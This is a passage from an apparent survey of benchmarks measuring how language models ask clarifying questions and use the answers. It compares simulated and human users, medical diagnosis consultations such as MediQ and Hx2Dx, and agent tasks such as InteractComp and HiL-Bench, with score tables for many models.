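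Accuracy also depends on how the answerer works out its reply. GPT-4.1 was right 75.2% of the time when it answered directly, and 90.9% when it reasoned step by step and wrote code to check the board. By the formula for noisy answers, a question that splits the possibilities evenly yields 0.19 bits at the lower accuracy and 0.56 bits, almost three times as much, at the higher one.

Wrong answers can also distort a ranking when each model answers its own questions, so Claude Opus 5's last place in Potash's game with Wikipedia paragraphs is weak evidence of how well it asks questions.

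### Unhelpful replies

*ClarifyMT-Bench*, from December 2025, tests how a model reacts when the reply to a clarifying question doesn't resolve the ambiguity. It has 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question and six kinds of reply, all prepared in advance. The model reads the exchange and decides whether to ask again or answer. It should answer after a precise reply or a refusal to say more, and ask again after a vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong reply.

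The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, rounded to whole numbers, for five of the ten models. The last row gives the calculated percentage for a model that always asks again.

| Model | Precise | Vague | Off-topic | Contradictory | Wrong | Refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 85 | 91 | 89 | 89 | 39 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 95 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 36 | 75 |
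| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 49 | 96 | 95 | 97 | 84 | 15 | 72 |
| o3 | 56 | 73 | 77 | 68 | 55 | 57 | 64 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97 | 37 | 60 | 42 | 39 | 73 | 58 |
| Always asks again | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 |

A high score on one kind of reply may reflect a habit more than good judgement. Gemini-2.5-Flash asked again after 97% of contradictory replies, but it also did so after about half of the precise replies and 85% of the refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B tended to answer regardless of what the user had said. A model that always asked again would have a higher average score than either o3 or Qwen-2.5-7B.

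Whether a model seems to ask too much or too little therefore depends on the mix of replies. Qwen-2.5-7B would look excellent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 needlessly hesitant if all users were cooperative, but their order would reverse if all users were vague or contradictory.

The questions and replies already exist, so these scores can't show whether a better question would have drawn a better reply. The wrong replies can also be easy to recognise, such as a claim that Paris is the capital of Germany, whereas a questioner would have no similar way to notice that a traveller had said "Friday" instead of "Saturday".

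### Simulated customers and real people

A free-form simulated user writes a new reply to whatever the model asks. In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 such simulators with 451 people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The people and simulators played the same customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. GPT-5.2 was always the agent.

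The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulators tended to volunteer more information than people did and to object less when something went wrong. People wrote no more than three words in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, a person playing a customer returning an air purifier gave details only when asked and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three in the same role.

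Zhou, Sun and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100 that measures how closely simulators match people in behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

How τ-bench measures success may explain part of the gap. The benchmark automatically compares the final database with one expected result, but people judged that 71% of the sessions that failed this check were successful. Some people may have accepted a reasonable outcome that differed from the expected one.

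The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score considerably. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's 115 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of them when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

They then gave 18 of the tasks, sorted by how often the agent had succeeded in five sessions with a simulated customer, to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded, it succeeded in 30.8% of sessions with US participants. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded in 39.0% of sessions with people.

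Chance may explain some of the improvement on the hardest tasks. An agent can fail five times in a row on a task it would sometimes complete, so it would probably have scored above zero in new simulated sessions too. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by chance, because the agent's average with simulated customers was above 60%.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of sessions) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The simulated results matched those for African American Vernacular English speakers less closely, so a simulator that matches one group may misrepresent another.

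### What people leave out

In Ask2Decide, where a model plans routes, shifts and similar work, people and simulated users differed most in how they reacted to a wrong plan. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the answerer in 79 sessions, producing 321 replies. In 43% of their replies after a wrong plan, people said or hinted that something was wrong but left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated user left that fact out in 7% of its replies.

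If a rejection includes the missing fact, the agent can repair its plan without asking a question. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was unworkable in 48.5% of sessions with the simulated user and 32.9% of sessions with people. After revisions, these rates fell to 6.1% and 7.6%. The agent therefore looked worse at initial planning with the simulated user, but better at recovering after feedback. With 66 simulated sessions and 79 human ones, even the difference in first plans could be due to chance.

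Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a calibrated simulator, CalOp. Before each reply, a program randomly chooses how CalOp will behave, such as whether it rejects a plan without explanation and how long its reply should be, using rates from the human sessions. A language model then selects the facts that the question covers. A second call to the model writes the reply, with real replies from other tasks as style examples.

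CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies after a wrong plan, close to the human rate. Across 11 measures, including reply length and the number of facts per reply, it differed from people about half as much on average as the ordinary simulator did. But about half of the human replies came from participants whose behaviour was used to set CalOp's rates, so the comparison wasn't fully independent.

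CalOp, the more realistic simulator, also gave wrong or invented answers 1.1% of the time in a test where the ordinary simulator gave none. A script that asked CalOp about every hidden fact in turn found the best plan in 21 of 22 tasks. In the remaining task, CalOp mentioned a football match but didn't say that the person couldn't attend.

It is less clear that CalOp gives more accurate scores. The agent's final plans were about equally good whether people, CalOp or the ordinary simulator answered its questions, and the differences were within the margin of error.

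### Replies that only look human

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark of 109 coding tasks with simulated users based on recordings of real people working with coding agents. Each simulated user is given what the original user wanted and when that person stepped in. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user either sends a message or stays silent.

Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and had to pick the real user. They picked the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgements (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), where guessing would give 50%, so they could tell the two apart only slightly, if at all.

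A simulated user can produce a convincing transcript and still leave out information. Depending on the agent, the simulated users covered only 71% to 74% of the original users' requests. Some omissions are reasonable, because an agent may already have done what the original user had to request. The annotators judged only which session looked real, so their verdicts don't show whether the agent received the same information as in the original session.

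Quality scores for simulators can miss such problems too. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026). For example, some revealed their requirements too early, some approved broken work and some favoured a particular agent. A useful quality score should fall when a simulator has one of these faults.

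They tested four earlier sets of scores. The sets adapted from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the faults, and VISTA's detected five. The behavioural part of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index detected none. All four sets missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. Even the VISTA score that best detected approval of broken work almost always rated groups of users with this fault above groups of normal users.

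Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then proposed their own set of scores, which detected all ten faults. But they had designed the set in response to the gaps they found, and they counted a fault as detected if any one score fell reliably. When only half of the simulated users in a group approved broken work, the scores meant to compare groups still couldn't identify the faulty group.

### Remedies and their costs

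Calibrating a simulator requires recordings of people doing the same kind of task, and separate recordings to check the result. A better prompt may not be enough. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, its excessive politeness decreased, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% for people, and its score on their index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

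Running a test with several simulators shows whether a result depends on one of them, but each extra simulator requires another full set of sessions. Using several simulators also can't correct a bias they share. The τ-bench agent looked better with most general-purpose simulators than with people, so averaging results across those simulators would preserve much of the error.

People can also check a sample of the answerer's recorded replies against the hidden facts. This can reveal wrong or invented answers, and it takes fairly little effort because nobody has to take part in a live session. But it doesn't show how the session would have gone with a real person answering.

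Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The set should cover every subject area and include both easy and hard tasks. Researchers can then check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

Even a small human check takes time. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so 150 sessions would take about 23 hours of participants' time for each agent. If the agent succeeded in 63.6% of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a gap as large as the 14 points between people and the most favourable simulator, but not to rank two agents only a few points apart. People have to repeat the sessions for each new agent because it will ask different questions.

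## Separating poor questions from poor use of the answers

Even with a reliable answerer, a model can fail because it asks the wrong questions or mishandles good answers. In the Lisbon–Oslo example, one session ended with the wrong flight because the model asked irrelevant questions, and another because it forgot the budget. To tell these failures apart, researchers rerun the task with one thing changed.

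| Control | What changes | What a gap suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | The model answers from the opening information alone | If it does better when it may ask, its questions helped | A different prompt, or more time to reason |
| Full information | The model gets every missing fact at the start | In the normal session, it failed to obtain facts it could have used | Tidier presentation, hints in the selection of facts, or a memorised case |
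| Trace transfer | Several models answer from one finished record | They differ in how well they use the same replies | Background knowledge that fills holes in the record |
| Facts released in stages | The model gets every fact over several messages, whether or not it asks | It misuses information that arrives during a conversation | The model didn't know that more facts were coming |

The controls are most useful together. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time without questions, 60% after asking its own and 90% with full information. Asking questions closed only a quarter of the gap, and the cause could be poor questions or poor use of the answers. If a second model, which also scores 50% without questions, reads the first model's record and scores 85%, the record contained most of the information needed. If every model that reads the record stays near 60%, the record is probably missing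 important facts.

### Guessing from the opening facts

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions into consultations. The questioner starts with a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and can question a simulated patient before choosing an answer. In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble sleeping, little appetite and no energy, and the questioner must choose the best of four drugs. Two of the drugs are antidepressants, so a model that has seen many exam questions can make a reasonable guess without asking anything.

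To measure such guessing, they ran the test without letting the model ask questions and varied how much information it received. On cases from the MedQA exam collection, GPT-3.5 chose correctly 55.8% of the time with the full record and 45.6% with the opening facts. With only the exam question and the options, it scored 36.7%, compared with 25% for a random choice among four options.

Newer models are better at guessing the answer from incomplete information. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking answered roughly 60% to 70% of MediQ cases correctly from the incomplete description alone. Giving it the full record raised its score by only 22 to 28 percentage points, so even perfect questioning could not have raised it by much more.

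A test can remove this advantage by varying the hidden answer while keeping the opening facts the same, as in the flight example. If half of a test's patients with the same chest pain are having a heart attack and the other half have pancreatitis, a model that always answers "heart attack" is right about them only half the time. With *m* equally common answers, any fixed guess is right at most 1/*m* of the time.

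The method has a drawback, because real patients don't divide evenly between diagnoses. A doctor who suspects a heart attack first is using real knowledge but gets no credit for it on a balanced test. The method is also hard to apply to exam collections, because each patient has only one record and the makers would have to invent the others.

### The same facts in a different form

When Li, Balachandran and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the option of asking questions, its accuracy on the MedQA cases fell from 45.6% to 42.2%. Across all the models and both case collections in the study, accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% in relative terms. Poor questions can't fully explain the drop, because the models asked nothing in most cases. The longer prompt, with its choice between asking and answering, may also have lowered accuracy.

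The researchers then edited GPT-3.5's finished records by removing repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph about the patient. Accuracy rose to 47.9%, although the edits added no new facts. The questions had therefore brought in useful information, but GPT-3.5 had failed to use some of it when it was spread across a conversation.

Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied this problem on a much larger scale in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions for coding, mathematics, writing and other tasks into short pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn until the model gave a correct answer or had received every piece, so even a model that never asked a question would eventually get everything it needed.

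In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that receives the melting rate last may already have answered "three hours". Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, and the model has to change its earlier answer to be correct.

The 15 models, which included GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average, in relative terms, when the facts arrived in stages. Rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95% of their original performance when they got the same pieces as a single list. The staged version was more lenient in one respect, since a model could make several attempts and needed only one to be right.

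Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the facts. The table gives average scores on four of the six tasks.

| How the facts arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with every piece | 76.6 | 66.5 |

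The last row is the clearest evidence that models misuse information they have. The final message contained every fact, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did with the list alone. The main difference was the preceding conversation, which included the model's own earlier attempts. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then hold on to them.

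The models could often still solve the problems, but less reliably. Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times. The score marking a model's best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

These results date from May 2025, and the conversations differ from a question-asking test. Nobody told the models that the opening message was incomplete, and the user kept volunteering facts. A model may use a fact better when it has just asked for it. The experiment therefore shows that misusing information can cause a large loss, but it does not measure the loss when a model asks its own questions.

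### One record, several models

In a trace transfer, every model reads the same questions and answers, so differences in their final answers can't come from the questions. Zhou and colleagues gave other models completed AR-Bench sessions from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-405B and asked for the solutions. Accuracy still varied considerably. Larger models did better on the situation puzzles and number guessing, and also did well on the detective cases.

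The differences were especially large on the situation puzzles, but AR-Bench scores those by how many text characters an answer shares with the reference answer, so a model's writing style could affect the result. The number-guessing result is more reliable because an answer either matches the secret number or doesn't. A record may still leave several numbers possible, though, and a short program could count them to show whether the model failed to deduce the answer or lacked information.

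Huang and colleagues did the same with finished games of Twenty Questions and also found that stronger models identified the target more often from identical records. Some of these failures must come from poor use of the answers. But the answers may fit several objects, and a model that knows more about objects, or about what people tend to choose in these games, will guess better among them.

By contrast, the models solved MT-InfoSeek's logic problems when Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts, so their failures in normal sessions came from not obtaining enough information. Whether a model struggles more with asking or with using the answers therefore depends partly on the task.

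Researchers can also keep the final answerer fixed and change the questioner. *ALFA* (2025) did this with MediQ. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always decided when to stop and which diagnosis to choose, while different models wrote the questions. A difference in accuracy then suggests that some models wrote better questions, but a small difference doesn't prove that the questions were equally good. The fixed model may be too weak to benefit from better ones. Similarly, Llama-4-Scout's play in Battleship barely improved when it got better questions.

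Another control replaces the model's question with a random one. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) used 50 synthetic patients and showed each model between a quarter and all of a patient's facts. The model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or refer the patient to a doctor. If it asked for a fact, it chose it from a list of those still hidden.

Qwen3.8-27B asked for an available fact 105 times. It gave a diagnosis in 67.6% of these cases after receiving the fact it had chosen, and in 57.1% after receiving a randomly chosen one. It gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of all 105 cases with its chosen fact and 38.1% with a random one. Of the diagnoses it gave, about the same share were correct with its chosen fact (64.8%) as with a random one (66.7%). Choosing the fact seems to have made the model more likely to give a diagnosis, but not more accurate when it gave one.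 The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and a random fact is a strong baseline here because every fact on the list came from the patient's own record.

The models also disagreed about when they had enough evidence. In 137 of 200 situations, at least two of the three models chose different actions when given identical facts. When every fact had been revealed, Qwen3.8-27B still asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Yang and Wu had turned off extended reasoning for GPT-5.6 Terra but not for the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

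### Diagnosis with and without the full record

Medicine suits these controls because a case report already contains the facts a model would have to discover. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, built EviMed from 1,000 cases, 200 from each of five collections, and broke each case into small separate facts. A simulated patient answers questions about symptoms and history, revealing at most two facts per reply, and a second simulated role supplies test results. The questioner has 16 turns.

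The ten models' average success rate was 53% with full information and 33% when they had to obtain the evidence themselves. The table gives averages over the five collections for six of the models. "Facts uncovered" is the share of a case's facts that the model obtained.

| Model | Success with full information | Success with own questions | Facts uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0% | 56.8% | 43.9% |
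| GPT-5-mini | 74.9% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.8% | 46.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 22.3% | 50.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 37.9% | 12.9% | 29.7% |

GPT-5-mini diagnosed more patients than DeepSeek-V3.2 when both had the full record, but fewer when they had to ask. It also uncovered far fewer facts, so weak questioning is a likely cause. Qwen2.5-7B uncovered more facts than GPT-5 but diagnosed less than half as many patients, which suggests that it made poor use of the answers. However, coverage counts all facts equally, and GPT-5 may have found fewer but more useful ones.

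Long and colleagues then split the work between two models. One questioned the patient, and the other organised the evidence, made the diagnosis and checked whether the evidence supported it. The table gives the average success rate for each combination of models.

| Questioner | Qwen2.5-7B diagnoses | GPT-5-mini diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.6% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 51.5% |

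Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5-mini as the diagnosing model, which uses the answers, raised success by 24 to 32 points. Making the same replacement for the questioner made almost no difference with one diagnosing model and lowered success with the other. For this pair, the choice of diagnosing model seems to matter much more than the choice of questioner.

The two jobs weren't fully separate, though, because if the diagnosing model found the evidence insufficient, it told the questioner what was missing. With GPT-5-mini in that role, Qwen2.5-7B uncovered 63.9% of the facts, compared with 46.0% when it worked alone. GPT-5-mini therefore improved the questions as well as the diagnosis.

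A full-information control measures how much missing evidence lowers performance overall, but it doesn't show which facts matter most. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) removed one type of finding at a time from 469 cases and asked Llama-3.3-70B for a diagnosis without letting it ask questions. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms, and 7.1 without the physical examination.

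A questioner that asks only about symptoms would therefore miss much of the most valuable evidence. Symptoms can still be important despite these figures. When Wong and colleagues removed only the symptoms, the remaining test results could often point to the same disease, but in a real consultation, a doctor usually needs the symptoms to decide which tests to order.

Wong and colleagues also let the model ask questions about the incomplete cases. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), ordinary questions recovered less than two points when laboratory results were missing and about one point when imaging was missing. MedClarify, a system that picks questions by expected information gain, recovered 11.5 and 23.7 points, respectively. The large difference suggests the ordinary questions were poor. But MedClarify also revises the probability of each diagnosis after every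 answer, so better use of the answers may have contributed.

### Hx2Dx Arena

The most recent of these medical comparisons, *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, November 2026), turned 1,000 *NEJM* case reports from 1992 to 2026 into simulated consultations. Its name combines the medical abbreviations for history (Hx) and diagnosis (Dx).

The questioner starts with one sentence that gives the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit. On each of up to 50 turns, it can ask the patient a question, request an examination or test, or give its final diagnosis. The patient answers only what the questioner asks, using a script that contains only what a patient could plausibly know. A separate program returns the original test results, including X-rays and other images. If the treating doctors never performed a test, the questioner learns that the result is unavailable.

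Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, retrieves the results and grades the diagnosis. A diagnosis counts as a success if it is correct or partially correct. A partially correct diagnosis identifies the right kind of disease but not the specific one.

Each case also has a full-information version, in which the model receives the patient's script and all the test results in a single prompt. For the trace transfer, Ravenda and colleagues took the records of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best model in the consultations, removed the diagnoses, and had all seven models diagnose the cases from what remained. The last column of the table gives the share of its loss that each model recovered with GLM's records.

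| Model | Full case | Own questions | GLM's record | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% | 71% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% | 65% |

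Every model scored 25 to 37 percentage points lower when it had to conduct the consultation itself. GPT-6 Luna ranked first when given the full case but only third when it asked its own questions. When given the record of GLM's consultation, Luna scored slightly higher than GLM did, although that difference could be due to chance.

Counting only fully correct diagnoses lowers the consultation scores considerably. GLM 5.3 Flash falls to 36.6%, and the three smallest models, at the bottom of the table, each fall below 8%. The order of the top four stays the same.

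Asking more questions didn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their scores differed by 22 points. Most models' consultations were slightly longer when they ended in a wrong diagnosis, probably because difficult cases take longer. However, GLM 5.3 Flash requested considerably more tests than any other model, which is consistent with MedClarify's finding that test results provide much of the evidence.

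### How far the records support the conclusion

Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is gathering information, not reasoning about it. The results for the three smallest models support this best. With GLM's record, their success rates roughly doubled and they recovered about two thirds or more of their losses, so they could make better diagnoses than their own questions allowed.

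But besides questions and raw answers, GLM's record included its written interpretations of the medical images. A small model that can't read a scan could rely on GLM's description, and would then benefit from GLM's reasoning about the evidence as well as from its questions. The questions may also have revealed which diseases GLM suspected, even though Ravenda and colleagues removed its private reasoning.

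For the other models, most of the loss remained. GPT-6 Luna was still 27.6 points below its full-information score when it used GLM's record. Ravenda and colleagues attribute such gaps to facts that GLM never obtained. This is plausible, since GLM had to request evidence one item at a time and could miss a decisive test. The best and worst models were also closer together with GLM's record (11 points apart) than with the full case (29 points), as one would expect if the record lacked facts that the stronger models could have used.

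Poor use of the answers could also cause some of the same loss. The full case organises the evidence, whereas GLM's record spreads it over a long conversation. GPT-3.5 did better on MediQ when researchers only tidied up its record, and GPT-4o did worse in Laban and Hayashi's experiment even after receiving every fact. In MT-InfoSeek's clinical pathways, GPT-5-mini gave the wrong recommendation in more than a quarter of the sessions where it had obtained all three missing findings.

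The full case may also reveal more than a perfect questioner could learn. It contains only tests that the treating doctors chose to perform, and those choices are clues to what they suspected. The models may also have seen some of the published cases during training, and a complete report is easier to recognise than a one-sentence referral. Both effects would raise the full-information score and exaggerate the loss from questioning.

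Hx2Dx therefore provides good evidence that better consultations would help, especially for smaller models, but it doesn't establish how much of the remaining loss comes from missing facts. Researchers could measure that by rewriting GLM's records as organised case reports and giving them to the same models. Any improvement would show how much accuracy the models had lost because of the conversational form. Researchers could also present each complete case through a prepared conversation that included every result. If a model still scored below its full-information result, it would have lost accuracy despite having all the facts.

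## Whether agents ask for what they need during work

In guessing games and logic problems, the questioner usually knows that something is missing and can get it only by asking. An agent, which is a language model that carries out a job with tools such as a search engine or a code editor, can also look for the missing facts or make a reasonable assumption. Suppose a developer tells an agent to retry failed payments but doesn't say how many times. The number may be in a settings file, so the agent should look there first. If the project has no rule, three attempts is a common choice that few developers would object to. But if the company has agreed on a limit with its bank, only a person can tell the agent, and a wrong guess could be expensive.

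The agent therefore has to notice that information is missing, judge whether it can find that information alone and, if it can't, ask without wasting a person's time. A test built on real work measures all three skills together, so a low score has more possible causes than it would in a test built on a game.

### Search agents that seldom ask

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether search agents ask before they answer an ambiguous question. The benchmark was first released in October 2025, with 210 questions in English and Chinese. Each question describes something obscure, using only features it shares with something famous. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it in the air. The answer is hornussen, though baseball also seems to fit. In hornussen, a Swiss game, players strike a plastic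 puck with a long rod and defenders block it with wooden boards. Only GPT-4o, which answers the agent's questions, can see those details.

The agent has ten rounds, and in each it can search the web, ask the answerer a yes-or-no question, or give its final answer. The prompt includes a warning that most questions have hidden complexities and that the agent's first understanding is probably incomplete.

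| Model | Rounds spent asking | Accuracy | Accuracy without the search tool | Accuracy with the hidden details supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.9% | 13.7% | 25.2% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 13.1% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.6% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 65.3% |
| o3 | 15.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.8% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
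| GPT-4o-mini | 74.0% | 7.1% | – | – |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the 17 models, although it asked only one or two questions per task. Its accuracy almost doubled when it could ask questions but not search. All eight models that Deng and colleagues tested without the search tool did at least as well as they did with it. Searching is little use until the agent knows what to look for, and having the tool seems to have made the models ask less.

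Deng and colleagues then required a minimum number of questions on a sample of 50 tasks. GPT-5 answered 20% of tasks correctly when it could use as many of the 20 rounds as it liked, and 40% when it had to ask at least eight questions first. It could therefore ask useful questions but usually didn't. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve, even though it asked more than 11 questions per task on average. It answered only 2% to 6% of tasks correctly, compared with 4% to 8% when free to choose.

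The low accuracy is partly due to the design. The makers chose descriptions that point to the wrong answer. They also tested the questions on three models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and revised any that at least two could answer without asking. A person who took the description to mean baseball might not see a reason to ask either. The low rate of asking is more informative, because the models were instructed to look for missing information.

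### Blockers in coding and database tasks

Coding tasks make good tests of work because a program can check the result. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives agents underspecified versions of real software problems and separates three steps: detecting that information is missing, asking a targeted question and using the answer. Interaction improved performance by up to 74% over working without it.

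HiL-Bench, which Scale AI released in April 2026, makes the gaps harder to find. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) adapted 150 software tasks, in which the agent changes a large existing codebase, and 150 database tasks, in which it answers a question by writing an SQL query. Human annotators placed 1,131 blockers in the tasks, three to five in each. A blocker is a gap, ambiguity or contradiction that only the answerer can resolve.

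| Type of blocker | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing says how short a quick stop is |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | A program must handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it or rewriting it |
| Contradiction | 22% | A request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in southern California |

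Agents discover many blockers only after they start work. A request for "quick pit stops" seems clear until the agent opens the database and finds no definition of "quick". Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task without access to the database. The model resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most of the blockers.

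The annotators rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a conventional value, such as three retries or network port 8080. They also made sure that the missing information appeared nowhere in the agent's files and that resolving one blocker didn't reveal another. Independent reviewers went through every task five or six times.

Each task then had to pass two automated checks. The reference models could solve no more than 5% of attempts without asking questions, and at least one model had to come close to a 90% success rate when every blocker was resolved in advance. The first check makes lucky guesses rare, and the second removes tasks that are too hard even with full information. HiL-Bench's outcome score is therefore much better evidence about whether models ask for what they need than a score on MediQ, where models often guess the diagnosis from the opening facts.

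Llama-3.3-70B answers the agent's questions. It compares each question with the task's list of blockers and returns a prepared answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question", as it also does for broad questions. A question that covers two blockers resolves only one.

In a check against human labels, Llama accepted 91% of the valid questions. If Llama's errors were independent, an agent that asked exactly the right four questions would get all four answers on the first attempt only 69% of the time. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but the reply "irrelevant question" suggests that the matter isn't worth pursuing.

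### The price of a question in Ask-F1

HiL-Bench's process score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either measure is low:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

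Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers. Its recall is 4/5 = 80%, but its precision is 4/50 = 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5%. The table adds three agents that face the same five blockers.

| Questions | Blockers resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Can complete the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 of 5 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% | No |
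| 50 | 5 of 5 | 10% | 100% | 18.2% | Yes |
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% | No |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | No |

Ask-F1 ranks the second agent below the third and fourth, although only the second can finish the job. Whether that ranking is sensible depends on how burdensome the questions are and how harmful mistakes would be. If each reply takes two minutes, answering 50 questions takes a developer 100 minutes. That is too long for a task the developer could do in an hour, but worthwhile if a wrong solution would waste two days. Ask-F1 uses the same formula in both cases, whereas value of information would distinguish them.

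As printed, the formula also counts every question that targets a blocker as relevant, so asking about the same blocker twice doesn't lower precision.

### The results of April 2026

The April results cover four models. "Solved" means that the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts, a measure called Pass@3.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
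|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |
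| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |

The two GPT models asked one or two questions per task, although tasks averaged almost four blockers and each blocker needed its own question. More than half of their questions addressed a blocker, so their main problem was asking too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved far more blockers in the database tasks, but almost two thirds of its questions there did not address one. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, but only about a quarter of its questions in the software tasks addressed a blocker.

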